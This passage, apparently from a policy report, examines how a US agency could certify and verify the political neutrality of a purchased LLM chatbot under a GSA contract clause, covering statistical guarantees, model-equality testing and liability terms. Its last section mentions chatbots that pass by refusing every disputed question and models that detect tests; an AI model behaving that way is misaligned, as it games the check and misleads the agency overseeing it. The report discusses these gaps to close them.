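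The questions do not stay secret for long, because the supplier's servers receive all of them during the test. The agency should use each one only once.

### Statistical guarantees for LLM behaviour

Researchers have developed methods that attach a statistical guarantee to an LLM's answers. The method closest to the supplier's certification is in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) compare a model's answers to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. They sample prompts from a defined population, such as prompts preceded by jailbreaks or random text, and calculate bounds on the probability that the answers are unbiased. For most of these populations, the method doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so an agency could use it on a hosted chatbot. The bounds apply only to the population the tester defined.

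A different approach changes the answers until they meet a target. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Mohri and Hashimoto split each answer into separate claims and delete the least certain ones. They decide how much to delete by using answers that people have already checked. The method could guarantee that 80% to 90% of answers contained no errors while keeping most of the original text. A 98% guarantee would presumably require deleting more. Deleting claims could also make a political answer less balanced if the deleted claims were one party's arguments.

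The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the ones people checked. It is also an average over all questions, so the method could do well on opening hours and badly on taxes. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) offers bounds for the worst-served users as well as the average, and can adjust for some changes in the questions. The adjustment requires information about how the questions have changed, which is not available in advance for new topics such as a future political controversy.

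### Proving which model the agency tested

A test result is useful only if the public gets the model that the agency tested. The simplest check is to compare the two models' answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test that compares samples of a service's answers with samples from a reference model. Across a range of alterations, the test's median chance of detection was 77% with about ten answers per prompt. They applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 had a different distribution of answers from a model using Meta's published parameters.

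An agency that buys a closed model has no published parameters to compare, but it can save the model's answers from the day of the certification and compare new ones with them. A difference shows that something has changed, though the change might be harmless. Zava reports that the final GSA clause also requires contractors supplying agentic systems to provide a summary of recorded routing decisions, which could show which model handled a request. This duty covers only what the system already records.

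Secure hardware that can document a training run can also document a test. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues use it to run a benchmark and sign a report identifying the model and the test. The hardware hides the model's parameters from the auditor and the questions from the developer. This would prevent secret questions from reaching the supplier's servers in readable form. Their prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

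The same kind of hardware can later confirm that the live service uses the tested model. Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 and found that it was less than 7% for most typical LLM queries. As with hardware reports about training, this proof is weakest when the supplier owns the machine. The report must also cover the system prompt and filters, since a supplier could change those without changing the parameters.

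A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on trusted hardware. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved that a model with 13 billion parameters had performed a computation correctly, and each proof took less than 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per answer, the 600 test answers would take 150 hours, which is just about practical. The 100,000 answers the public receives each month would take 25,000 hours. An agency could instead ask for proofs of a small random sample of these public answers, chosen after the supplier has given them.

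### Alternatives to certifying a rate

A supplier can certify its process, for example by stating that it tests every version on 600 questions before release. A reseller can usually make this statement honestly even if it knows little about the underlying model. But such a certification does not guarantee that the chatbot is free of slant, and neither does the final GSA clause's duty to make reasonable efforts.

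The supplier can also disclose results without promising anything, for example by reporting that version 4.1 slanted 72 of 600 answers. The agency can then ask for a lower price or choose another chatbot, and it can sue if the supplier invented the figure. It has no remedy for the slant, because it knew about the slant when it bought the chatbot. The Business Software Alliance (2026) proposed a version of this, in which contractors would disclose which LLMs they use and the clause would not impose its duties on developers.

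Notice and repair gives the supplier time to correct a fault before the agency ends the contract. This suits a model whose behaviour can change unintentionally. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) suggested allowing 30 or 60 days. A repair makes future invoices true but does not correct earlier ones that the supplier knew were false. If the right to repair covered those too, a supplier could safely hide a fault until the agency found it.

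An outside auditor reduces the temptation to choose easy questions, but a supplier can still rig an outside test, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did. The agency should therefore choose the auditor and keep the questions secret. The subject of the audit also matters. Both trade groups wanted contractors to be able to rely on existing documents such as SOC 2 reports and FedRAMP authorisations. These mainly assess security controls, so they could support a statement about who can read the agency's data, but they contain almost no evidence about political slant.

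Protection for good-faith errors is the most contentious option. The alliance wanted a good-faith effort to count as compliance with the neutrality principles, and wanted contractors to be able to rely on a provider's documents unless they actually knew of a breach. The coalition asked for a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, where a provider refuses to cooperate.

Resellers have a reasonable case for an "actual knowledge" standard, since they can't force a large developer to answer questions. But that standard would protect a supplier that deliberately avoided finding out, while the False Claims Act would not. A contracting officer probably could not narrow the False Claims Act by agreement, because the Contract Disputes Act, which governs most disputes over federal contracts, does not authorise agency heads to settle claims involving fraud.

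A better term would limit the supplier's liability to a repair and a price reduction only if the supplier ran the agreed test, disclosed every result and reported any fault within seven days. This would protect a supplier that tested carefully and was wrong, but not one that never tested. California's SB 53 similarly requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere.

### What the final GSA clause adopted

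The alliance filed its comments in July 2026. Several other trade groups filed theirs on August 3, including the Professional Services Council (PSC), which represents government contractors. PSC (2026) asked for a phased timeline and less burden on small businesses, among other changes.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the final clause |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of effort instead of guaranteed truthfulness | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement; Business Software Alliance | Largely met |
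| A standard cap on decommissioning costs | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Met, at 25% of the affected order |
| No duty to report trivial breaches within 72 hours | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Met; only material violations count |
| Objective standards for testing bias | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement; Association for Competitive Technology; Business Software Alliance | Apparently not met |
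| A fixed period for repairs | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement; Association for Competitive Technology | Apparently not met |
| A standard attestation form | Business Software Alliance | Apparently not met |
| A safe harbour when a provider refuses to cooperate | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Apparently not met |
| A phased timeline | PSC | Apparently not met; the clause took effect after three weeks |

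GSA mostly reduced what suppliers must promise and did less to define the tests. According to the clause as Will quotes it, the government can test for "other factors determined by the Government", and a supplier cannot work out from that wording what counts as passing.

Responsibility for other companies' models is also partly unresolved. Will reported that Palantir had called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's probabilistic system. The main contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause, but its duty to use best efforts in vetting subcontractors is easier to defend than a guarantee of how their models will behave.

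### Are narrow certifications too easy to satisfy?

A supplier can satisfy the rewritten certification with a poor chatbot. A chatbot that refused every question about a disputed policy would pass because it gave no slanted answers. Another might give a balanced first answer but take a side when the user asks a follow-up question. A supplier that passed could advertise its product as "certified neutral", which claims far more than the test showed.

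The scoring rule can close the first gap by counting an unjustified refusal as a failure, as OpenAI's own test of political bias does. The agency can add separate tests for Spanish questions and for conversations of several turns. Each added test takes more reading time and makes a good chatbot more likely to fail by chance. If a good chatbot has a 3.3% chance of failing each test, it has about a 15% chance of failing at least one of five independent tests. The contract could also forbid the supplier from describing the result in broader terms than the certification uses.

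The agency can learn more about real use by having the reviewers score 600 logged answers to political questions every three months. This would avoid the problem of models that detect tests and would cover new controversies. The supplier could then certify the rate for the previous quarter, which matters more to the agency than performance on a prepared list.

The agency would have trouble proving a broad certificate of neutrality false, even though it appears to promise more than a narrow one. A narrow certificate gives the agency a claim it can enforce but leaves out any fault that nobody thought to measure. For those faults, the agency would have to rely on its right to suspend the chatbot or end the contract.
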